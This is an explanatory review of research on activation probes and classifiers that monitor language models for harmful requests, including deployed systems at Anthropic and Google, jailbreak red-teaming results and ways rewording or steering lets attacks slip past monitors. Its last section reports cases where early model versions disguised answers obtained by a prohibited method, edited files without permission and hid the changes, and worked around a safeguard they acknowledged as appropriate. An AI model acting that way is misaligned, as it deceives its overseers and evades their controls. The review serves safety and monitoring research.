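A harm probe can mistakenly track the wording of requests, as well as the model's upcoming refusal. Suppose every harmful request in a training set mentions poison or explosives, and every harmless one is about cakes or holidays. A probe could match all the labels by detecting dangerous vocabulary, and would then flag a parent's question about which garden plants could harm a toddler. To find out whether a probe detects harm or wording, researchers test it on requests where the two don't coincide.

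### Near-perfect scores that do not carry over

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case against treating a probe's score as recognition of harm. The researchers trained probes on seven open models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test requests from the same collections as the training requests. The researchers then tested the probes on collections not used in training.

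The harmless half of the training data came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful half came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The new test sets were Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. The table shows the share of requests the probes labelled correctly.

| Model and harmful training set | Familiar requests | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
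| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The Llama probe missed nearly every new harmful request. Random guessing would have caught half of them, so the probe had learned something that made these requests look harmless. One likely candidate is whether a request is phrased as a question or an instruction. As its name suggests, ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions. A probe that had only learned to tell the two apart would do almost perfectly in training and miss almost every request in AdvBench.

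These figures depend on the threshold each probe uses to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If all the new requests scored lower than the familiar ones, a probe could miss most of the harmful new requests while still ranking them above the harmless ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues report accuracy and not AUROC, so their results don't show how well the probes ranked the new requests.

They also trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar collections ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. Because a program that doesn't understand meaning can score nearly as well as the probes, a high score on these collections is poor evidence that a probe detects anything deeper than vocabulary, though this doesn't prove that the probes rely on vocabulary.

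### Removing the harm but keeping the sentence

In a more direct test, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones and leave the rest unchanged, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these harmless versions. The table gives results for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

| Model | Accuracy on original requests | Harmless versions that the probe flagged | Rephrased harmless versions that the probe flagged |
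| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 76% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 74% | 0.2% |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the requests even after the harm was removed. Rephrasing these harmless requests eliminated most of the false alarms, so the probes must have been responding largely to AdvBench's phrasing.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers told GPT-4o to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A language model could read that as a misspelling and recover the harmful meaning, which would give the probe some reason to flag it. The researchers also did not test rephrased versions of the harmful originals. If the probes had still flagged these, they would have been using meaning as well as phrasing.

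Single words can also set off a probe. On XSTest's harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), the false-block rate was 40% to 80%. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness in probes that act as keyword extractors, and gives examples of harmless discussions of game strategy that were flagged by most of the probes.

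The models did much better than the probes. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of them whether requests were harmful, they classified 96.5% to 100% correctly, including requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. So a probe can fail on requests that the model can identify as harmful. But the researchers asked the models only about the ordinary collections, not the versions with swapped words, which would have been a harder and more useful comparison.

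### Were they reading the right place?

Zhao and colleagues found their harm signal at the last token of the instruction, and a separate refusal signal at the template tokens after it. Wang, Wei and colleagues mainly read the last token at the last layer. They don't describe a chat template. If they used none, the last token is the end of the request, which is roughly where Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal. But without a template, nothing marks the text as a user's message, and the last layer is where the model determines its next token. This setup is therefore an imperfect test of Zhao and colleagues' harm signal.

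The probes also transferred badly from the other layers tested. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe flagged 33% of AdvBench as harmful at the first layer, 46% at the middle layer and 43% at the last.

The first-layer result suggests another shortcut. Probes there classified 94% to 98% of familiar requests correctly, even though activations at that depth contain little information from earlier tokens. The probes may have relied on little more than the final token, which for a question is usually a question mark. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) strips closing punctuation from every request for this reason. AdvBench's requests all end in a full stop and most of Alpaca's do not, so punctuation alone would separate the two almost perfectly.

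Mishra and colleagues tested the right position, in 15 models with their usual chat templates. On familiar requests, Latent Guard and the other activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On 2,248 requests with misleading wording, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless ones with an alarming verb, Latent Guard's median AUROC fell to 0.62.

A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each kind did better, at 0.81. However, two classifiers trained on the same examples without the model's activations scored 0.79 and 0.81. They used a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a small separate model computes to summarise a text. For most of these requests, then, using the model's activations gave no advantage over using the text alone.

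The one clear exception was harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the simpler embedding classifier. The probe had this advantage in all 15 models. The activations therefore contain some information about harm that the embedding lacks, although extracting it took thousands of labelled examples.

### Wording without refusal

If the score at the end of the instruction depends so much on wording, it could also depend on whether the model is about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues devised a test for this that compares two models, A and B, on the requests that one refuses and the other answers. Let π_AB be the AUROC of A's score for predicting A's own refusals on those requests, and π_BA the same for B. Their statistic is

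Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If A and B had the same score as each other on every request, Π would be zero. For every request in this set, one model refuses and the other answers, so a score that predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7 must predict B's with an AUROC of 0.3. Π rises above zero only if each model's score follows its own behaviour.

For Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the last token of the instruction and 0.23 at the last template token. It was 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. This is good evidence, from many more models than the original experiments covered, that the earlier position reflects the request and the later one reflects the coming reply. The test can't rule out a plan to refuse that all the models share, but every pair of models disagreed on at least 115 requests, so their plans were far from identical.

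One harmless request illustrates both findings. It asks for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the end of the instruction, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B mistakenly refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the template token, because the model was about to refuse. A monitor at either position would therefore wrongly block this user on one of the two models.

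### Matched pairs

Reworded requests still differ in topic. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, removed most of that difference by using 450 matched pairs of requests. One request might ask for help adapting a malicious program to attack someone else's computers, and its partner for help analysing the program after an attack. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz checked and labelled them by hand.

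Schwarz used the difference-of-means method to compute a direction for each of five models from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests. Schwarz then applied both, unchanged, to the matched pairs. The table shows results for the main set of 70 pairs.

| Model | AUROC on ordinary requests | AUROC on matched pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners blocked |
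| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The monitors caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests on the same topics. Such a monitor would block most of a security team's ordinary work.

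The same monitors blocked at most three of XSTest's 250 harmless requests, so a developer who relied on that test would have concluded that they hardly ever block legitimate users. But most of XSTest's harmless requests use a dangerous word while asking about an innocent subject, whereas the harmless request in a matched pair is about malware or poison.

### Why correct rankings don't produce a usable threshold

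In 83% to 93% of the main pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner, even though nearly all the harmless requests were blocked. A small example shows how both can happen.

| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware | 9 | 8 |
| Medicines | 6 | 5 |
| Locks | 3 | 2 |

The harmful request scores higher than its harmless partner in every pair. But a monitor receives one request at a time and has to compare its score with a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 2.5, it catches all three harmful requests and blocks two of the three harmless ones. At 5.5, it catches two harmful requests and blocks one harmless one. At 8.5, it blocks no harmless requests but catches only the harmful one about malware. The average of the miss rate and the false-block rate is one third at all three thresholds, and no other threshold gives a lower average.

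In this example, the topic accounts for most of the score, and the harmful action adds only 1. If each topic's contribution were known, the monitor could subtract it and separate the requests perfectly.

Schwarz also checked whether the original threshold was just badly placed, by choosing new thresholds on some of the matched pairs and testing them on the rest. The average error was still 23% to 33%. Other kinds of classifier, trained on the same ordinary requests, made the opposite mistake of missing harmful requests. They caught only 20% to 67% of them, while blocking at most 21% of the harmless partners.

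The probes had picked up something about the requested action beyond the request's vocabulary. Two classifiers based on words and word fragments, trained on the same ordinary requests, scored only 0.54 and 0.57 on the matched pairs, compared with 0.70 to 0.86 for the probes on activations. But this signal was too weak relative to the influence of topic to support a decision.

### Training on the distinction

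Training doesn't push a probe to distinguish between requests on the same topic unless the data includes such requests with different labels. Schwarz therefore trained new probes on matched pairs, using three of the models' activations at the last token of the user's request. On held-out pairs, their AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995. Probes trained on the main set also reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets.

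This recovers the distinction, but it doesn't show that the probes detected the model's recognition of harm. Text-only classifiers trained on the same pairs reached 0.908 to 0.955, and adding activations to a text-only classifier's prediction brought no measurable improvement. The wording of the pairs evidently contains clues to which half is harmful, and either kind of classifier can learn them.

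The experiment also changed both the training data and the token position, so the improvement could come partly from reading a better position. The original monitors took the largest value of each activation entry across all tokens in the request, instead of reading the activation at the end of the instruction. This may have made the topic problem worse, because a single word like "malware" can set an entry's maximum, and both halves of a pair are likely to contain it.

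Developers may not need pairs that resemble their final test. Schwarz also fitted probes to about 3,000 reviewed requests in 43 harmful and harmless categories, none of them from the matched pairs. On the main set, these probes caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of harmless ones, far better than the original monitors. On the other three sets, they blocked only 5% to 14% of harmless requests but also caught fewer harmful ones, 56% to 91%.

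This study supports only limited generalisation. All the requests are synthetic, in English and only one message long, so they don't show how often such cases arise in real use. Nobody else labelled them by hand. An AI judge agreed with 94% of the labels, but it rated the two halves of a pair as having the same form only 72% of the time, so the pairs are less closely matched than the name suggests. Two of the five models, Llama and the smaller Qwen, were versions that other people had modified to stop them refusing. The main results come from one way of reading activations.

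### Carrying over to new collections

The most favourable evidence comes from Llorente-Saguer, whose method Schwarz adapted. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests in 12 small models, then tested them on a set that also included harmful requests from two other collections and harmless ones from XSTest. The average AUROC was 0.982, and with 1% of harmless requests wrongly blocked, the directions detected 80% of harmful ones.

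A difference in training data probably helps explain why this result differs from the collapse that Wang, Wei and colleagues found on new datasets. Llorente-Saguer's harmful training examples were instructions, like the harmless ones, so the probe couldn't separate them by spotting questions. With that shortcut and the punctuation removed, a harm direction can carry over to new collections. Schwarz's probes started from the same two sources and also did almost perfectly on ordinary requests, but they failed on matched pairs. Handling an unfamiliar collection is therefore an easier test than making an unfamiliar distinction within a familiar topic.

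Requests can also be unfamiliar because they are in another language. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English requests and tested them on translations into nine languages. When the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, the probes' AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language. When they trained and tested on XSTest, whose harmful and harmless requests resemble each other, the AUROC was 0.997 in English and 0.993 in French, but 0.79 in Telugu and Swahili and 0.56 in Amharic. A second model gave similar results.

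Poor translation doesn't fully explain the drop. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese requests matched the originals about equally well when the researchers translated them back into English. But the drop on the harder requests was 0.21 in Telugu, compared with only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese.

Balani and Panda conclude that the model represents harm more weakly in these languages. This fits the earlier finding that harmful and harmless prompts are often harder to tell apart outside English, but there are two other possible explanations. First, the model might represent harm along a different direction in Amharic, which their probe could miss because it was never trained on that language. Second, although they describe the probe as reading harmfulness, it may partly have been detecting refusal, which is less reliable in Amharic. They applied the chat template and read the last token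 of the whole input, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal.

### When the model misses the harm too

In all these tests, a low score on a harmful request could mean that the probe misread the model or that the model registered little harm. Karne provides evidence for the second explanation, using 647 harmful requests written in three versions, from indirect to blunt. Judge models and people checked that the intent stayed the same. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

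Karne measured the harm signal at the last token of the instruction, in standard deviations of the scores for harmless prompts. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. For these requests, the softer wording lowered the signal by 3.8 standard deviations. Even among equally blunt requests, those the model answered scored much lower than those it refused.

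The harm signal fell along with the refusals on the softer requests, so the model probably did not recognise many of them as harmful. If it had recognised the harm and helped anyway, the signal should have stayed high. A probe could therefore measure the model's recognition accurately and still miss a dangerous request. Training the probe better would not fix this unless the activations contain some other trace of the harm.

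The same sensitivity to wording affects separate safety classifiers. Karne tested one, Qwen3Guard, by computing the average change in activations from indirect to blunt versions of a request and adding it to the classifier's activations as it read indirect requests. The classifier then flagged 100% of them, up from 26%, with no change to the text. A shift computed entirely from harmless requests had nearly the same effect, so the classifier seems to treat bluntness itself as a sign of harm.

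### What the text cannot settle

Schwarz expresses the general difficulty in a formula:

H = h(T, I, C)

H is the correct label, harmful or harmless. T is the text of the request, I is the user's intent, and C is the context, which includes the user's role, the target and whether anyone has authorised the work. The formula means that the correct label can depend on T, I and C at once, and it isn't meant to be calculated.

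A monitor that reads activations has access only to T. If a company's security team and an attacker send the same request for a program that tests passwords on the company's server, the monitor must give both requests the same score even though H differs. The same is true of the identically worded questions about poisonous plants.

This limit doesn't explain the failures on matched pairs. The requested action was written into the text of those requests, so T differed within each pair, and probes trained on such pairs could tell the two requests apart. The original monitors blocked legitimate requests because of how Schwarz trained them and where they read, which developers can fix with better data.

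Users can explain who they are, but anyone can claim to work in security. If a developer trains a probe to lower its score when a prompt contains such a claim, an attacker can lower the score by typing one. Schwarz suggests that systems use evidence they can verify, such as a user's authenticated role or proof that they own the server, along with rate limits and human review. Those checks should stay on even when the score is low, and a high score shouldn't automatically override trusted information about the user.

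### After a model is steered to comply

Researchers can also keep the requests the same and change the model's willingness to help. In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) altered images to steer models towards complying with harmful requests. They designed the images to have the same effect on the activations as removing the refusal direction, so a monitor that reads that direction should lose much of its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

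That would be a failure for a harm monitor, because the requests are just as harmful after the steering and their scores should stay the same. The monitor would stop working when the model stopped refusing, which is when a developer would need it as a second line of defence.

The same loss is expected in a monitor of willingness, because steering makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests. If the model is equally willing to answer harmful and harmless requests, an accurate willingness monitor gives both the same score, and its AUROC for detecting harm is 0.5. A monitor that still showed a strong disposition to refuse would be inaccurate. A fair test of a willingness monitor would compare its scores with whether the model then answers or refuses, not with harm labels.

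A harm signal read elsewhere can persist after this kind of change. Llorente-Saguer compared ordinary chat models with versions whose refusal direction other people had removed, and the AUROC for detecting harm differed by no more than 0.003. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports the same result for Qwen models. The main comparison used models with at most 1.3 billion parameters and mostly ordinary test requests. It therefore shows that the signal doesn't depend on the refusal mechanism, but not that it would pass Schwarz's test.

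Llorente-Saguer also compared two directions from the same chat models. One was computed from the largest activation values across the request, and the other from the last template token, where Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction. The two directions were 73 degrees apart, yet both detected harm well on ordinary tests, with an AUROC of at least 0.91 even when each was applied to activations read by the other's method. A refusal direction can therefore work as a harm detector on ordinary requests, and a developer may not discover the difference until something makes the model more willing to help.

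## Monitors in deployed systems

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both run probes on the activations of their commercial models to catch misuse, and have published how they built the probes. They trained them on labels for harm, not for refusal. But a label for harm can describe either the user's request or the whole exchange, and a probe trained on whole exchanges may also learn to detect that the model is already helping.

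### From requests to exchanges

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's first system, which used separate language models to check Claude's inputs and outputs. Anthropic generated the training examples for these classifiers from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%.

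Probes need much less compute than separate classifiers because they use activations the model computes anyway. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons. The probes were applied only to the prompt, so the labels described the request. The better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that takes 2% as much compute to run as the main model.

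One design appended a question to each prompt, asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and used a probe to read the model's activation at the end of that question. As in behavioural tests that ask a model to judge a request, the question itself may prompt the judgment being measured.

The researchers did not test these probes against people trying to evade them. Their *red-teamers*, people who try to break a system's safeguards, had attacked other versions of Claude without knowing about the probes.

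*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The details here come from the paper's first version, released in January 2026, and the abstract of the later conference version gives the same main results. The labels now describe the whole exchange, because a reply that looks harmless alone can look harmful as the answer to a particular question.

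A linear probe reads Claude's activations on all traffic while Claude is replying. If its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the text of the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Each z is a score before σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1, so positive numbers point towards harm. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the classifier can outweigh the probe.

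### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

The system has to stop a harmful reply before it is complete, so the probe must produce a score at every token. But each training exchange has only one label, a number between 0 and 1 from another classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. If an exchange turns harmful halfway through, that label is wrong for the first half.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. During training, they averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens:

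z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Averaging scores over 16 tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering a flag. If one token scores 10 and the 15 before it each score −2, the average is −1.25. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, because that requires storing only one number.

They also gave each position in the exchange a weight in the training loss:

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

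Suppose a harmful exchange has average scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions. The positions get weights of about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so training hardly penalises the probe for scoring the harmless opening as harmless. If the same scores came from a harmless exchange, nearly all of the penalty would fall on the mistaken score of 3. Penalising that false alarm is useful because one flag is enough to block the rest of a reply.

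The probe reads every layer of the model. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

Reading every layer improves detection but makes it harder to tell what the probe has detected. In the steering experiments on open models, the signals for harm and refusal were mixed in some layers and nearly separate in others. A probe that reads all the layers can combine the two signals in whatever proportion best fits its labels.

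### What a probe on the reply picks up

Anthropic describes the activations as reflecting something like "this seems harmful" before Claude has formulated a response. The probe would then be detecting Claude's recognition of harm. The paper shows how well the probe detects harmful exchanges, but not whether its signal comes before the decision to help.

One result does suggest that the activations add information. On red-teamers' attempts, the scores of the probe and a text classifier agreed less than the scores of two text classifiers did. The extra information could be the model's recognition of harm or its readiness to comply. Anthropic could investigate by applying the probe to harmful requests at the end of the instruction and comparing the scores of those Claude then refuses with the scores of those it answers.

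After the reply begins, the signals are even harder to separate. Suppose a model has started to name a poisonous plant for the uncle's tea. The activations now reflect the request, the dangerous text written so far and the model's readiness to continue, but the exchange has only one label for all three. A high score shows that the model is helping, but not whether it recognized the harm.

How developers label refusals also affects what a probe learns. When a model refuses the poisoner, the exchange contains a harmful request but no help. If developers label it "harmless", the probe has to learn the difference between a harmful request and harmful assistance. If they label it "harmful", the probe can ignore the reply. The "harmless" label makes more sense when the probe is used to stop responses, especially since refusals seemed to lie further along the harm directions that Chua and colleagues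 computed than harmful answers did.

It can be unclear whether a probe is responding to harm or to compliance. This matters to a developer who wants to know why the model answered, but not to one who only wants to stop dangerous replies, because the monitor should stop the reply in either case.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool than the model's output, because an attacker can't easily manipulate internal representations. Karne's experiment gives reason to doubt this, because softer wording reduced both Gemma-4-31B's harm signal and its refusals. Anthropic's red-teamers attacked the complete system, so their results don't show how well the probe would withstand attacks alone. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

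### Cost, refusals and red-teaming

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the final system with three earlier designs.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads whole exchanges | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
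| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in compute. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. The second stage uses nearly all of the remaining compute. Anthropic estimates the total at about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

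The refusal figure comes from a month-long *shadow deployment*, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. Between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic announced the 0.05% as a rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is a rate on all queries. Some of those may have been harmful, so the false-block rate could be lower than 0.05%.

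The announcement also describes an 87% drop in refusals from the original system's 0.38%. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, the drop is only about a third. The other two designs in the table refused less often than the final system.

Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They discovered one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack obtained answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. This is good evidence that a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works across many questions, is hard to find. The lower vulnerability rate is weaker evidence because it rests on one discovery. A second discovery would have raised the rate to 0.010, above the rates of both preceding designs.

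### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google drew on their findings for the probes it has deployed in Gemini. Security experts labelled the requests in short examples, and the researchers added synthetic conversations that turn malicious over several messages. The study's probes use activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and aren't applied to its reply, so they can't detect whether the model has already started to help.

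The main difficulty was long inputs, which for Gemini can reach about a million tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 4, surrounded by 99,950 tokens of code that each score −1. The request alone averages 4, but the whole input averages about −1, so a probe that averages over all tokens misses it. In the tests, a linear probe of this kind missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs. An *attention probe*, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 88%.

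The researchers therefore designed probes that score the worst part of the input instead of averaging over all of it. *MultiMax* takes the highest token score from each of several scoring heads and adds them up. Another design computes a weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example, a window inside the harmful request would still score 4. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically generates and tests programs, found another design that performed about as well.

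Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long inputs, because a million-token input has about a million chances to trigger one. One version of MultiMax caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

The table gives error rates for five of the monitors. The last is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to judge whether each request is harmful.

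| Monitor | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
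| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The new designs largely fixed the problem with long inputs. They still flagged 5% to 7% of harmless security requests, even though the training data included such requests. Including them is the remedy that the failures on matched pairs suggest.

The last column is the most relevant to what the probes detect. A language model had reworded these attacks, and the researchers used a judge model to check that the replies were harmful. The attacks are therefore close to the cases where a monitor is most needed, because the model has not refused. The rolling-window probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, missed more than two in five of them. Prompted Flash missed only half as many, so the text still contained evidence of harm, but the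 error rates can't show whether the model failed to register the harm or the probe failed to detect it.

This weakness is hard to see in the paper's overall score, a test error of 2.6% for the selected probe, because the formula gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. The researchers chose these weights because attacks are very rare in real traffic.

They also paired probes with a prompted model. The probe clears requests that score below a lower threshold and flags those above an upper one, and the prompted model classifies the rest. When Flash classified 8% of the requests, the error was lower than for either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting, costing about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request, also had a lower error than Flash alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap, however, so the saving is better established than the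 gain in accuracy.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a service receives a million requests and one in a thousand is harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. If the service blocked every flagged request, about 11 of every 12 blocks would be mistakes.

In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-block rate, the share of flags that are correct is

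πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

which here is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%.

Suppose a second, more careful classifier reads only the flagged requests. It confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first stage | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
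| After the second stage | 855 | 200 | 19% |

The second stage removes 98% of the false flags but adds 45 missed requests. It adds little compute because it processes only about 1% of the traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the total compute as the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of harmless requests that reach it. If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model and the second classifier uses 25%, the total is 0.1% + 0.01 × 25% = 0.35% of the main model's compute.

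These figures assume that the two stages make different mistakes. The harmless requests that reach the second stage are those the first wrongly flagged. If the same alarming words trigger both monitors, the second might wrongly flag half of these requests too. That would produce 4,995 false flags, and 85% of all flags would be false. Anthropic's probe and text classifier agree less than two text classifiers do, which should make such shared mistakes less common.

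The share of flags that are false also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If only one request in 100,000 were harmful, the million requests would include ten harmful ones. The original two stages would catch eight or nine of these and still flag about 200 harmless requests, so 96% of the flags would be false.

At Anthropic's published rates, a million exchanges would lead to 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. If one exchange in a thousand were harmful, the system would miss at least half of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, because it refuses only 500. Attempts to get help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably much rarer, so most of the 500 refusals could be false positives even though the refusal rate is very low.

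A developer can accept more false flags when the consequences for the user are milder. When Anthropic released a more capable model in June 2026, it chose a broader filter with milder consequences. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that queries on some topics go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user whose query is wrongly flagged gets a weaker answer instead of none. These safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests.

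Anthropic also uses evidence about the user that activations can't provide. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable is the version for everyone, with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes, which provide the kind of verified evidence that Schwarz recommends.

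### Models that break rules they have registered

A monitor that tracks recognition can catch a model's misbehaviour only if the model recognises that something is wrong. Anthropic has published a few cases in which its models apparently did. Most come from *system cards*, the reports on testing that developers release with new models. The cases involve agents that broke rules while carrying out tasks, so they are evidence about recognising violations, which may or may not harm anyone.

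The most detailed cases involve early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published in April 2026. One version obtained the answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then tried to disguise how accurate its answer was. Another found a way to edit files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's history. In a third case, a safeguard blocked the model from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it. *Agentic AI*, an article about the card, puts the rate of such episodes below 0.001% of interactions.

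Anthropic examined the model's internal *features*, patterns of activation that researchers label by what seems to trigger them. Features labelled as concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the relevant reasoning. Anthropic concluded that these versions were aware their actions were deceptive, even where their written reasoning left this unclear. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the card, adds that Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals. The cases therefore look more like knowing violations committed to complete a task than attempts to cause harm.

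The labels limit what we can conclude from these features. When a model hides a file, a concealment feature could reflect the act of hiding without any recognition that the act is wrong. The same feature might be active while a model writes a spy story. The third case is the most convincing because the model also acknowledged in words that the block was appropriate.

Anthropic's wider search for misbehaviour also has a selection problem. According to *Section 4b*, another summary of the card, an automated system sampled transcripts from training, picked out those with feature activations at the 99th percentile, and filtered them for concerning behaviour. In one transcript, a strategic-manipulation feature was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria used to grade it. But a cut-off at the 99th percentile picks out about one item in a hundred even if nothing is wrong.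 To know how informative a feature is, researchers also need to know how often it is equally active in innocent transcripts.

Anthropic's interventions provide stronger but more complicated evidence. *White-Box Interpretability*, also a summary of the card, reports that features for "transgressive action" promoted the act at moderate strength but led the model to refuse at high strength. This may be because the features represent a type of action, as the harm direction in Llama seemed to represent dark subject matter. A moderate push would then make that action more likely, while a strong one would also bring in its associations with wrongdoing.

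If the signal behaves the same way naturally as it does under steering, a monitor that flags only the highest readings could flag cases where the model was about to refuse and miss cases where it was about to act.

Other features in the same analysis fit the definition of a disposition better, because they both predict what the model does and alter it. Features labelled as positive emotions rose over the five actions before a destructive command, while those for negative emotions and rigour fell. Strengthening the positive ones increased destructive actions, and strengthening the others reduced them. The labels don't show that the model feels anything. A rise in the positive-emotion features is also too unspecific to use as an alarm, since it probably precedes many harmless actions too.

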